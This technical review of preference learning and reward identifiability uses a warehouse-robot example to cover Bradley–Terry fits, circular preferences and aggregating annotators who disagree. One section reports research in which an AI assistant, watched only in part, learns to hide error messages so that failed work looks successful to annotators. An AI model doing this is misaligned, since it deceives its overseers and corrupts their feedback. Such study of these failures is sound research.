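E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γ Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the best actions in each state and for no others. Ψ acts as a new set of long-run values. The best actions have to match it exactly, while every other action can fall short by any amount. Waiting could cost the robot 0.01 or 100 relative to driving on, and it would still drive on. Comparisons that determine the utilities up to potential shaping therefore provide more than the agent needs.

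Potential shaping also preserves the best policies when the environment changes. If someone blocks an aisle, a robot that plans ahead with the second function still finds the quickest way round, but one that only picks the highest-scoring move each minute might not. This guarantee doesn't extend to an aisle that was closed throughout training, because the utility fitted to it is arbitrary.

Data that depend only on long-run values transfer much less well. Skalse and colleagues prove that a utility function learned from such data can imply anything wherever the environment responds differently from before. This applies to demonstrations and to comparisons by regret, since regret can be calculated from long-run values alone. The proof assumes that a step's utility may depend on where the step leads.

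### What the annotator can't see

These results assume that the annotator sees everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide any error messages. An annotator who sees no errors can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or concealed a failed installation. If the annotator is optimistic, a failure with hidden errors looks better than the same failure with visible ones, and the assistant learns to hide them.

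When annotators see only part of each run, the standard method with unlimited comparisons learns how good each run looks to them, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues also consider a program that knows exactly what the annotator believes about unseen events. In some cases, the comparisons would then determine the true utilities of whole runs, again up to a constant. In others, they would leave enough ambiguity for an arbitrarily bad policy to look optimal. Suppose two warehouse runs differ only inside an aisle without a camera. The supervisor can only judge between them by assuming what happened in that aisle, so the program can't learn from that judgement which run was better.

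### Why mistakes are informative

A perfectly consistent annotator provides less information about utilities than a slightly erratic one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the utility gap between two options determines how often an annotator chooses the worse one, so we can estimate the gap from that frequency. If the annotator never chooses the worse option, the comparisons determine only the order of the options.

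Knox and colleagues show why this matters with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability, where losing is worth −10. A consistent annotator ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether winning is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action averages −0.5 in the first case and +0.5 in the second, so these rankings don't determine which action is better.

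The same problem can arise without randomness. Suppose the supervisor sees only one-minute clips and always prefers an ordinary minute to a minute with a near-miss. The supervisor's answers are the same whether a near-miss is as bad as half a minute of extra travel time or as bad as four minutes. Route A, which is three minutes faster than B but has one more near-miss, is better in the first case and worse in the second. Knox and colleagues prove that for any fixed clip length, some task has this problem.

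Even when annotators make mistakes, the inferred spacing between utilities depends on the curve assumed to convert utility differences into choice probabilities. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves that if this curve is unknown, the best policy can remain undetermined even when there are only two candidates. The usual curves, such as the logistic and the probit, give similar spacings. Suppose annotators prefer a slow walk to a fall 88% of the time and a run to a slow walk 73% of the time. A gamble between running and falling is then as good as a certain slow walk when the chance of running is 67% under the logistic curve, or 66% under the probit.

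An engineer can recover the spacing in other ways. Skalse and colleagues show that consistent choices between gambles over whole runs are enough to recover it, apart from potential shaping and a positive multiple. Kaufmann and colleagues note that ranking comparisons by strength, as their ResponseRank method does, can also determine the utilities up to a linear transformation. The response model also matters. If people judge by regret, even perfectly consistent answers determine the best policies, because only the best actions have zero regret. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proves that if people include the expected value of whatever follows a segment when judging it, their ranking of segments determines the per-step utilities up to a constant and a positive multiple.

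### When no utility function fits

If the model is wrong, the supervisor might still prefer A to B in 73 of 100 answers and B to C in 73 of 100, but prefer A to C in only 60 instead of the predicted 88. The majorities would still rank the routes A, B, C, but no set of utilities would reproduce all three rates.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition for a fit. Each item *y* must have a positive number h(y) such that, for every pair that annotators compare,

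P(y preferred to y′) / P(y′ preferred to y) = h(y) / h(y′).

The utility of an item is then the logarithm of its number. For the routes, the odds are 2.7 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, so they must be 2.7 × 2.7, or 7.3, to 1 for A over C, but the supervisor's answers give 1.5 to 1. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the same test using log-odds, which must add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Here they add up to about 1.6.

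A program will fit the model anyway. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the result is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each appears in the data. If every pair has the same number of answers, the fit predicts about 61% for A over B, 61% for B over C and 72% for A over C. It matches none of the three rates, and collecting more answers wouldn't correct this.

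The fit also depends on which questions the engineer asked. With 1,000 answers about A and C and 100 about each of the other pairs, the predictions become 56%, 56% and 62%, although the supervisor's preferences haven't changed. If the model were right, extra answers about one pair would only make the estimates more precise. A method that chooses its own questions can therefore shift the estimated utilities by concentrating on certain pairs.

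The fit can get the order wrong. Suppose A wins 55 of 100 comparisons with B and 51 of 100 with C, while B wins 73 of 100 with C. The supervisor prefers A to both B and C. When every pair has the same number of answers, however, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by total wins. B has 118 wins to A's 106, so the fit puts B first and predicts that A would beat it only 46% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* describes a similar reversal when annotators pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. The fitted ranking can then contradict the one they would give after careful thought.

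Utilities that pass the test may still measure the wrong thing. If inattentive annotators lean towards concise answers or familiar formats, and the strength of this habit adds up consistently from pair to pair, a Bradley–Terry model fits it perfectly. According to the same paper, such a habit can outweigh the annotators' considered preference, so a model that fits well can still rank some pairs the wrong way round.

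A good fit doesn't even require anyone to have utilities. Some teams create comparisons by taking the preferred reply from one source and the rejected reply from another. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the two draws are independent for a given prompt, the data always fit a Bradley–Terry model, and the utility of a reply is

U(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the reply's probabilities under the good source and the bad one. A reply with a 6% chance of coming from the good source and a 2% chance of coming from the bad one has a utility of log 3, or about 1.1. The utilities then reflect how the team built the dataset. If the team instead writes each good reply by editing a bad one, the draws aren't independent, and the researchers take this as a warning that the model may not fit.

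They also used a simulation to test their account of data that don't fit the model. They compared two sets of choice probabilities, one that fits the model and one that doesn't but has the same closest fit. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted utilities came close to the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities had fallen from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the set that fits the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the other.

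### How many answers it takes

Identifiability concerns unlimited data, but a large finite dataset can be much less informative than one might expect. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) gives the example of someone who always prefers the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. If an experimenter asks only about fractions strictly between 0 and 1, then after any finite number of answers, some continuous preference still agrees with all of them but ranks 0 above 1.

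Their solution is to assume in advance that more of something good is never worse. With this and some further conditions, every preference that agrees with the answers gets closer to the true one as the data grow. But a sequence of utility functions is certain to converge only if it is carefully chosen. In the warehouse, an engineer could require that extra minutes and near-misses never raise a route's utility. It is much less obvious what to require of a neural network that scores video clips.

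Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that govern how fast learning goes when the model is right. One is the margin, the true difference in utility between two items. At a margin of 1, the better item wins 73% of the time, and about ten answers are enough for the majority to be right 95% of the time. At a margin of 0.1, it wins 52.5% of the time, and reaching the same confidence takes over a thousand answers, so a margin ten times smaller requires roughly a hundred times as many.

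The other quantity is connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter in use. Suppose the supervisor compares ten routes only in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third and so on, with 100 answers per pair. If the routes are nearly equal, each fitted difference between neighbors has a standard error of about 0.2. These errors accumulate along the chain, so the difference between the first route and the tenth has a standard error of about 0.6. Comparing more of the distant routes directly would reduce it.

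For general utility functions, Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity by taking two candidate functions and dividing their average squared disagreement on the compared pairs by the variance of their difference on the items of interest. The connectivity λ is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of candidates. A value near zero means that two functions can agree on almost all the training comparisons and still disagree widely in use. The share of new pairs that the fitted function ranks correctly is then, with high probability, at least

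(share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² λ)

for any k. Here D is a constant, and the complexity term grows with the flexibility of the utility function and shrinks with the number of answers.

In simulations, low connectivity reliably led to poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity helped when margins were large but made no difference when margins were small, because almost every answer was then close to a coin toss.

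The researchers then fitted a utility function to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets of language-model replies. They tested all four functions on the UltraFeedback dataset, treating another model's judgements as the correct answers.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
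| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but came second, which suggests that connectivity matters. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, so their comparisons cover less of what the test covers. But this is a sample of only four datasets, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on data like its own. HH-RLHF also had larger margins and higher connectivity than PKU-SafeRLHF without being more accurate. Connectivity is still useful to engineers because they can calculate it before collecting any answers, whereas margins depend on the utilities they are trying to learn.

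### Preferences that run in a circle

In the examples so far, the majorities produced a ranking even when the model didn't fit, but some reasonable ways of choosing don't produce one. Suppose the supervisor judges routes by time, near-misses and battery use, and prefers whichever route is better on two of the three.

| Route | Minutes | Near-misses | Battery used |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 1 | 30% |
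| G | 14 | 0 | 25% |
| H | 12 | 2 | 20% |

F beats H on time and near-misses, H beats G on time and battery use, and G beats F on near-misses and battery use. A utility function that matched these preferences would have to satisfy U(F) > U(H) > U(G) > U(F), which is impossible. Such preferences are called intransitive. Adding features or using a larger network wouldn't help, because no model that gives each route a single number can reproduce them. With equal numbers of answers about each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three routes the same utility and predicts an even split for every pair, even though the supervisor always chooses the same route from a given pair.

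Wang and colleagues look instead for a policy that no other policy beats on average. If M(τ, τ′) is the probability that the annotator prefers trajectory τ to τ′, they seek the policy π that achieves

max over π, min over π′ of E[M(τ, τ′)],

where τ comes from π and τ′ from its rival π′. The solution is known as the von Neumann winner. It always exists if the policy can choose at random, and it wins at least half its comparisons on average against any rival. For the three routes, it takes each one a third of the time. Against F, for example, it then ties a third of the time, wins a third and loses a third.

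The proportions change if some preferences are stronger than others. Suppose F beats H in 90% of answers, G beats F in 70% and H beats G in 60%. The von Neumann winner then takes G 57% of the time, H 29% and F 14%. Each route's share is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two, so G has the largest share because the preference between F and H is the strongest.

The method treats the problem as a game in which each of two players controls a copy of the environment and the annotator decides who did better. When the comparison depends only on how the two runs end, Wang and colleagues prove that each player can use an existing algorithm designed for changing rewards, without taking the other player into account. For a small environment with *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps per run, getting within ε of the von Neumann winner takes at most about S²AH³/ε² comparisons,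 ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 32 billion comparisons. This is a worst-case bound, and a practical method may need far fewer, so it doesn't help in planning a project. When the comparison depends on the whole run, they bound the number of comparisons but not the computing time. The paper contains no experiments.

The von Neumann winner can also behave badly when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a cautious policy always walks slowly, while a reckless one runs 60% of the time and falls the other 40%. If annotators always prefer a run to a slow walk and a slow walk to a fall, the reckless policy wins 60% of the comparisons, however bad the fall is. Maximising expected utility would favour the cautious policy if falls were bad enough. The two approaches are certain to agree only if a utility function exists and the environment is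 deterministic.

### Markov decision contests

Long tasks are also difficult because the best action might depend on everything that has happened so far, and a robot can't store a separate rule for every possible history. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing state-action pairs instead of whole runs. Its model, the Markov decision contest, replaces the reward with a preference margin M((*s*, *a*), (*s′*, *a′*)), which measures how much better it is to take action *a* in state *s* than action *a′* in state *s′*. Swapping the two pairs reverses the margin's sign.

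Let x(s, a) be the share of time that policy π spends in each state and action over the long run, and x′ the same for a rival. Then π is optimal if

Σ x(s, a) x′(s′, a′) M((s, a), (s′, a′)) ≥ 0

for every rival, where the sum runs over all pairs of moments. When M is simply the difference between two rewards, this reduces to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The margin can also express strength of preference, so a fall can count for much more than a slow walk if the data include that information.

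Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, even when compared with policies that use the full history, though it may have to choose actions at random. They also show how to find it with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. For 100 states and 4 actions, the program has 501 variables, whereas the usual way of solving a game between policies would need one for each of the 4¹⁰⁰ policies that don't randomise. For larger problems, they propose an iterative algorithm, Hedged Policy Iteration, whose distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds.

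All three results require that every non-random policy eventually settles into the same set of states, wherever it starts. This condition is common in theory but demanding in practice. A warehouse robot that can wait anywhere violates it, because under a policy of always waiting, the robot stays where it started. Like per-step utilities, judging by moments can't express a standard such as "no near-misses at all" unless the state records past near-misses.

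The researchers tested their algorithm against an earlier method, Self-Play Preference Optimization, on 13 simulated robot tasks of up to 2,048 steps. On 12 of them, the confidence interval for their algorithm's learning efficiency was above the earlier method's or overlapped with it. They conclude that their algorithm learns significantly more efficiently, but overlapping intervals are also compatible with no difference. In 11 of the tasks, the preferences came from an ordinary reward, so a utility function would have worked too. The other two had circular preferences. In one, a walking robot was judged by the "better on two" rule, and the best policy was to satisfy each criterion equally often. Programs supplied all the preferences, so the experiments don't show whether people's answers require such methods.

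### How often are people's answers circular?

There is little evidence on how often people's preferences form cycles, in which they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Wang and colleagues support the claim that human preferences can be intransitive in this way by citing experiments that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. Those experiments show that cycles occur, but not how often they would occur when annotators compare robot clips or chatbot replies.

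Ordinary preference data can't show whether a person's preferences are really circular, because occasional mistakes also produce circles. If three items are equally good and an annotator compares each pair once, the answers form a circle a quarter of the time, and for routes A, B and C the figure was still 13%. To detect a genuine circle, the same person has to judge the same pairs many times, and the majority answers have to form a circle. If the person prefers one item in each pair 60% of the time, it takes about 65 answers per pair to be 95% sure of each majority, and people may start to remember their earlier answers. Combining answers from several people doesn't solve this, because a group's majorities can be circular even when no individual's preferences are.

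Colaço Carr and colleagues cite several studies in which methods that allow circular preferences outperformed reward-based ones on short tasks, mostly with language models. These results are at best indirect evidence that the preferences were circular. The methods differ in other ways, and the ones that allow circular preferences would also have an advantage if the preferences were not circular but failed the Bradley–Terry condition, as the snack choices in Si's paper did.

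A single score has large practical advantages. For 100 clips, a utility function requires estimating 99 differences, while unrestricted preferences require 4,950 probabilities. The score also works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. And a circle of preferences changes the best policy only if it involves the best options. Suppose route D takes 11 minutes, has no near-misses and uses 22% of the battery. By the "better on two" rule, D beats F, G and H, so the von Neumann winner always takes D. A Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of answers for each pair also ranks D first, even though it can't represent the circle among the other three.

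## Combining answers from people who disagree

Most preference datasets contain answers from many people. Suppose the warehouse asks all its staff, not just one supervisor, to compare routes A and B. The 60% who work in the office favour A, the quicker route, by 3 units of utility. The other 40% work on foot in the aisles and favour B, which has fewer near-misses, by 10 units. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an office worker picks A 95% of the time and an aisle worker almost never does. A therefore wins about 57% of the pooled comparisons, and a utility function fitted to them gives A a utility 0.29 higher than B's.

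Average utility is 2.2 units higher for B, since 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2. The pooled fit doesn't reflect this because making a strong preference stronger barely changes the choice rate. If the aisle workers favoured B by only 1 unit, they would still pick A 27% of the time, and the pooled rate for A would be 68%. Strengthening their preference from 1 unit to 10 lowers that rate to 57%, but going from 10 to 100 leaves it there, because they already choose B almost every time.

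### Comparing utilities between people

Averaging people's utilities makes sense only if one unit represents the same strength of preference for an office worker as for an aisle worker, and comparisons can't establish that. A 10-unit gap between two options may reflect strong feelings or just consistent answers, as with the careful and careless supervisors. If a program fitted each person's utilities and averaged them, annotators could gain influence by never contradicting themselves.

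*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) justifies averaging people's utilities with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If each person's choices among gambles are consistent, society's choices are too, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, and it concerns utilities derived from choices among gambles, not from comparisons of clips.

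Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, reach a similar rule by considering what comparisons can measure. Comparisons determine each group's utilities only up to an added constant, which can differ between groups. Suppose the office workers' utilities are 3 for A and 0 for B, and the aisle workers' are 5 for A and 15 for B. A rule that helps the worst-off group picks A, because A's lowest utility is 3 and B's is 0. Subtracting 25 from both of the aisle workers' utilities changes none of their answers, but the rule now picks B. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums avoid this problem. They weight everyone equally by default, but regard the choice of weights as a social question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

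### The pooled fit as a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when something that affects the answers is missing from the utility function's input. They call it hidden context, and the annotator's identity is one example. A Bradley–Terry fit to evenly spread comparisons still ranks items by total wins, and they show that this amounts to a voting rule, the Borda count:

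BC(a) = the average, over all items b, of P(a preferred to b).

Borda's rule gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. A voter's last choice gets no points from that voter, whether the voter finds it slightly worse than the others or disastrous. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, although poorer students may depend on it to afford college.

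Giving less weight to extreme preferences can also be an advantage, since the same paper warns that catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous. The pooled ranking matches the average-utility ranking if people's departures from the average follow the same well-behaved distribution for every item, independently of one another, so that disagreement acts like ordinary noise. The two rankings can differ when some items are more divisive than others.

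Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of readers.

| Summary | Utility for group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

Medium summaries score highest in the pooled fit by a narrow margin, although no group strongly favours them. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, but one could also call it a fair compromise. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe preference-learning losses as implicit voting rules. They point out that Borda's rule can fail to choose an option that beats every other head-to-head. This happened in the earlier fit, which ranked B first even though A won all its head-to-head comparisons.

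A Borda ranking also depends on which other items each item is compared with. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some options to others was enough to alter the ranking. However, many survey options are not things people would choose between. In the paper's main example, people said how likely they were to consider an electric car, which is a report about themselves and not a preference among the four possible answers.

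### Identical answers, opposite averages

Collecting more answers of the same kind can't reveal average utility. In a second warehouse, every worker might mildly favour A, by 0.29 units. They would also pick A 57% of the time, so anonymous answers from the two warehouses would look identical however many the engineer collected. Yet average utility favours A in the second warehouse and B in the first, so any method that uses only these answers must be wrong about one of the warehouses.

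Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this impossibility for annotators who never make mistakes. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any response model in which choice probabilities vary smoothly with utility, including Bradley–Terry. Recovering the average requires either further assumptions about how people differ or data that link answers from the same person.

### Noise, two camps or no preference

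*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives three possible explanations for an even split between two options. People may answer inconsistently, they may belong to two opposed camps, or they may have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. Anonymous forced choices fit all three explanations equally well. Researchers can distinguish them by repeating questions to the same person and offering an option to abstain.

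| Explanation of an even split | Two different people disagree | One person's two answers disagree | People abstain when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent answers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Real cases can be mixtures. Saravanan and colleagues score each answer as +1 or −1 and define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between people's average scores. They prove that

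P(two different people disagree) − P(one person's two answers disagree) = τ / 2.

In the first warehouse, two randomly chosen workers disagree about A and B 49% of the time, but a worker asked twice gives different answers only 5% of the time. In the second warehouse, both figures are 49%. Repeating a few questions would therefore be enough to distinguish the two warehouses.

Repeated questions show that camps exist, but they are a poor measure of how strongly each camp feels. An aisle worker with a lead of 10 picks A about once in 22,000 answers, so no practical number of repeats could distinguish that lead from a lead of 20. Having each worker compare A and B with routes that fall between them would work better. The smaller gaps produce measurable choice rates, and under the Bradley–Terry model they add up to the full lead.

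The formula assumes that, given a person's stable tastes, their two answers to the same question are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the program will treat noise as stable disagreement between groups. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data that met their assumptions. With 512 anonymous answers per question, up to 64 repeated pairs and up to 64 answers with an abstain option, it reliably identified whether to average out the noise, personalise or ask further. With anonymous answers alone, it did little better than guessing. Since few projects can collect this much data for every question, Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats for only a subset of questions.

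Existing datasets often have too few annotators per item for such checks. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or neither. The paper acknowledges that a 2–1 split could reflect a real difference in standards or one person misreading the post.

### What best-of-three choices add

Engineers may also want to know which tastes go together, for instance whether people who like one route tend to like another. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that engineers can't learn this from pairwise choices but can learn it from choices of the best of three items. The result holds even if a different person answers each question. It assumes that utilities across people follow a joint normal distribution, with an average for each item and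 a correlation for each pair of items.

In the simplest case, all the options have the same average utility, and people split evenly between any two of them, however the utilities are correlated. The economist Gerard Debreu's bus problem is an example. Suppose half of all passengers prefer red buses to blue ones, and half prefer company A's red buses to company B's. A Plackett–Luce model fitted to these pairwise choices gives all three buses the same utility, so it predicts that two-thirds of passengers will choose a red bus when all three are available. But if passengers care mainly about colour, half will still choose blue and the other half will split between the two red buses. If tastes for the three buses were unrelated, each would get a third. The pairwise rates are 50% in both cases, so only the three-way choice distinguishes them.

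For three items, the proof combines pairwise rates with best-of-three rates. If item *i* isn't best and *j* beats *k*, then *j* must be best, so

P(i, then j, then k) = P(j preferred to k) − P(j is best of the three).

This gives the probability of all six rankings. The researchers show that only one set of averages and correlations fits those probabilities, apart from changes that never affect choices, such as adding the same constant to every item's utility. They then extend the result to more items by combining overlapping groups of three.

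The number of answers their method needs grows with the square of the number of items, and they prove that no method can do fundamentally better. The number their guarantee requires also grows with the 24th power of 1/γ, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three items. If that ranking occurs 10% of the time, this factor alone is 10²⁴, so the guarantee is not useful for planning a project.

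Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the method on ordinary datasets of people's ratings or rankings of sushi, jokes and films. They gave each model one person's ranking of four items and had it predict which of two others the person preferred. Models that learned correlations from best-of-three choices were 1 to 5 percentage points more accurate than models that tried to learn them from pairs. However, a standard model with no correlations matched the best-of-three model, to the nearest point, in 14 of 16 tests. In the other two, the best-of-three model was two points ahead on sushi and one point behind on films. Most of the predictable variation came from some items being more popular than others.

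Correlations are more useful for choosing a set of options than for choosing one. For a menu with one sushi, every model without user data picked fatty tuna. For a menu with two, the standard model picked fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to similar people. The best-of-three model picked tuna and sea urchin, because sea urchin divides opinion and its fans tend to like tuna less. More people then found their favourite on the menu. Similarly, a warehouse might benefit from using correlations if it can offer staff two settings, but it would gain little if everyone must use the same route.

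### Learning a distribution of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each item a range of utilities instead of one number. In one version, item *a* has an average μₐ and a spread σₐ, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A divisive item gets a large spread, because its comparisons come out closer to even than its average would suggest. Another version divides the utility scale into fixed levels and learns the probability of each.

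The researchers tested this method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful chatbot reply and others the less harmful one. The program had no information about which instruction an annotator had followed. Differences between replies, rather than the spread of utility within each reply, accounted for 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness answers and 77% for the harmlessness answers. When the researchers combined the two sets, this share fell to 53%, so the method detected the conflict.

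They then tested the fitted functions on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. Each cautious score in the table is the value that a reply's utility should exceed 99% of the time.

| Utility function | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness answers only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness answers only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
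| Standard, all answers | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With cautious scoring, harmful replies received the higher score about half as often as with the standard function, but accuracy fell by two points. The experiment didn't test a chatbot trained on these scores.

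Caution works here because the conflict is between usefulness and harm, but elsewhere it could hurt a minority. For example, information about the Pell Grant is divisive because a few users value it highly. A normal curve is symmetric, so a wide spread would imply a risk of great harm as well as great benefit, and a cautious chatbot might leave the grant out. The method also draws each item's utility separately, so it can't represent two groups with opposite tastes, and the spread combines disagreement with ordinary mistakes. With only routes A and B to compare, the rate at which people choose one over the other isn't enough to determine any of the spreads.

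### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep one utility per item and change the loss instead. Their sign estimator chooses the utility function that is inconsistent with the fewest answers, regardless of how large its utility differences are. Wirth and colleagues described the same crude counting rule, but there is a new justification for it when people disagree. If people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority in every pair prefers the item with the higher average utility, so a function that matches every majority correctly ranks the items by average utility.

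The standard logistic fit lacks this guarantee because it underweights people with strong preferences. Aouad and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed feature differences, the fit averages people's tastes, weighting each person by the typical value of p(1 − p), where *p* is that person's chance of choosing the first item. This weight is 0.25 for someone who answers at random and close to 0 for someone who is nearly certain. Their formula implies that a person's influence levels off as their preferences become extremely strong, because the shrinking weight multiplies ever larger utilities, although they conclude that the fit ignores such people.

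The researchers tested the estimator on 200 simulated people. For each one, they gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of a real person's survey answers and asked how likely that person was to prefer each of two chatbot replies. With 200,000 answers, the angle between the fitted and true average weights fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs the fitted function misranked fell from about 13% to under 8%. The simulated people didn't meet the symmetry condition exactly, so the method tolerates some departure from it.

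The sign estimator can't handle the asymmetric tastes in the warehouse example. A's average lead over B is −2.2, with office workers 5.2 units further towards A than that average and aisle workers 7.8 units further towards B. Most answers still favour A, so the estimator makes the same mistake as the standard fit. Anonymous answers also can't show whether tastes are symmetric.

The estimator's error also shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving the error takes eight times as many answers, compared with four times for a correctly specified logistic fit. The count of contradicted answers changes in jumps, which gradient methods can't handle, so the researchers replaced it with a smooth curve that they made steeper during training. The estimator recovers the order of the items but not the overall scale of their utilities or the choice probabilities.

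### Weighting annotators by reliability

Some disagreement really is error, and crowdsourcing projects have to deal with people who click at random. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a reliability β for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (U(A) − U(B)))).

An ideal annotator has a reliability β of 1, one who answers at random has 0, and an "adversary" who reverses the right answers has −1. The BoRaEM algorithm alternates between estimating the utilities and the reliabilities.

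BoRaEM was only slightly better than ordinary Bradley–Terry on real answers. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 79.2% at judging which of two faces was older, and from 68.0% to 69.6% at judging which of two passages was harder to read. The organisers of the face dataset had already removed many unreliable workers. When the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the total, BoRaEM held up much better than the ordinary model. But both tasks have a right answer, so they don't test what happens when people want different things.

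In the warehouse example, the model predicts every choice rate correctly if A leads by 10, office workers have a reliability of 0.3 and aisle workers have −1. It does so equally well if B leads by 10, office workers have −0.3 and aisle workers have 1. Because the answers fit both versions equally well, the natural way to choose between them is to assume that most annotators are reliable. The program would then put A ahead by 10, instead of 0.29 in the pooled fit, label every aisle worker an adversary, and count their votes for B as evidence for A.

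This case is extreme because the two groups' preferences are exactly opposed. If the aisle workers shared most of the office workers' tastes, the program would assign them a low positive reliability and give their answers less weight, including those about near-misses.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply a related method to language models. They assume that each pair of replies has one true label: the first is better, the second is better, or they are tied. They estimate how often each annotator mistakes one label for another, use these error rates to infer the true labels, and drop the pairs they infer to be ties. They also give less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. If the annotators are equally reliable, a pair that splits them 3–2 gets a little under 60% of the weight of a unanimous pair.

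Trained models usually scored higher on automated benchmarks. With one base model and standard direct preference optimization, the win rate on a set of hard questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, although with another it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. These scores measure overall quality, so they can't show whether a minority's preferences were overridden. On MultiPref, the share of pairs treated as ties rose from 12% to 29%, and some of the added ties may have been real disagreements. The researchers found that annotators with very low reliability scores had mostly labelled few pairs. Their second dataset doesn't identify annotators, so they treated each answer position in the record as one annotator, and a single reliability score there may cover several people.

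A safer test of reliability is whether people give the same answer when asked twice. Office workers would repeat their choice between A and B 91% of the time and aisle workers almost always, so neither group would look careless. But even this test can favour one side. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators who judged harm more consistently also rated content as more harmful, by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The paper leaves open whether such filtering improves the trained model.

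### Linking answers from the same person

Shirali and colleagues show how a program can move closer to the average if it has pairs of answers from the same person, without knowing who that person is. The linked answers reveal how much people's utility differences vary. If *d* is the average lead of A over B and V is its variance across people, then

P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) V,

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and σ″ measures how it bends. The standard method keeps only the first term. Adding the second allows for the way a curved response distorts averages, and in a small simulation it moved the trained policy towards the best one. But the approximation works only for moderate disagreement. In the warehouse, d is −2.2 and V is about 41, so the formula gives A a 156% chance of being chosen.

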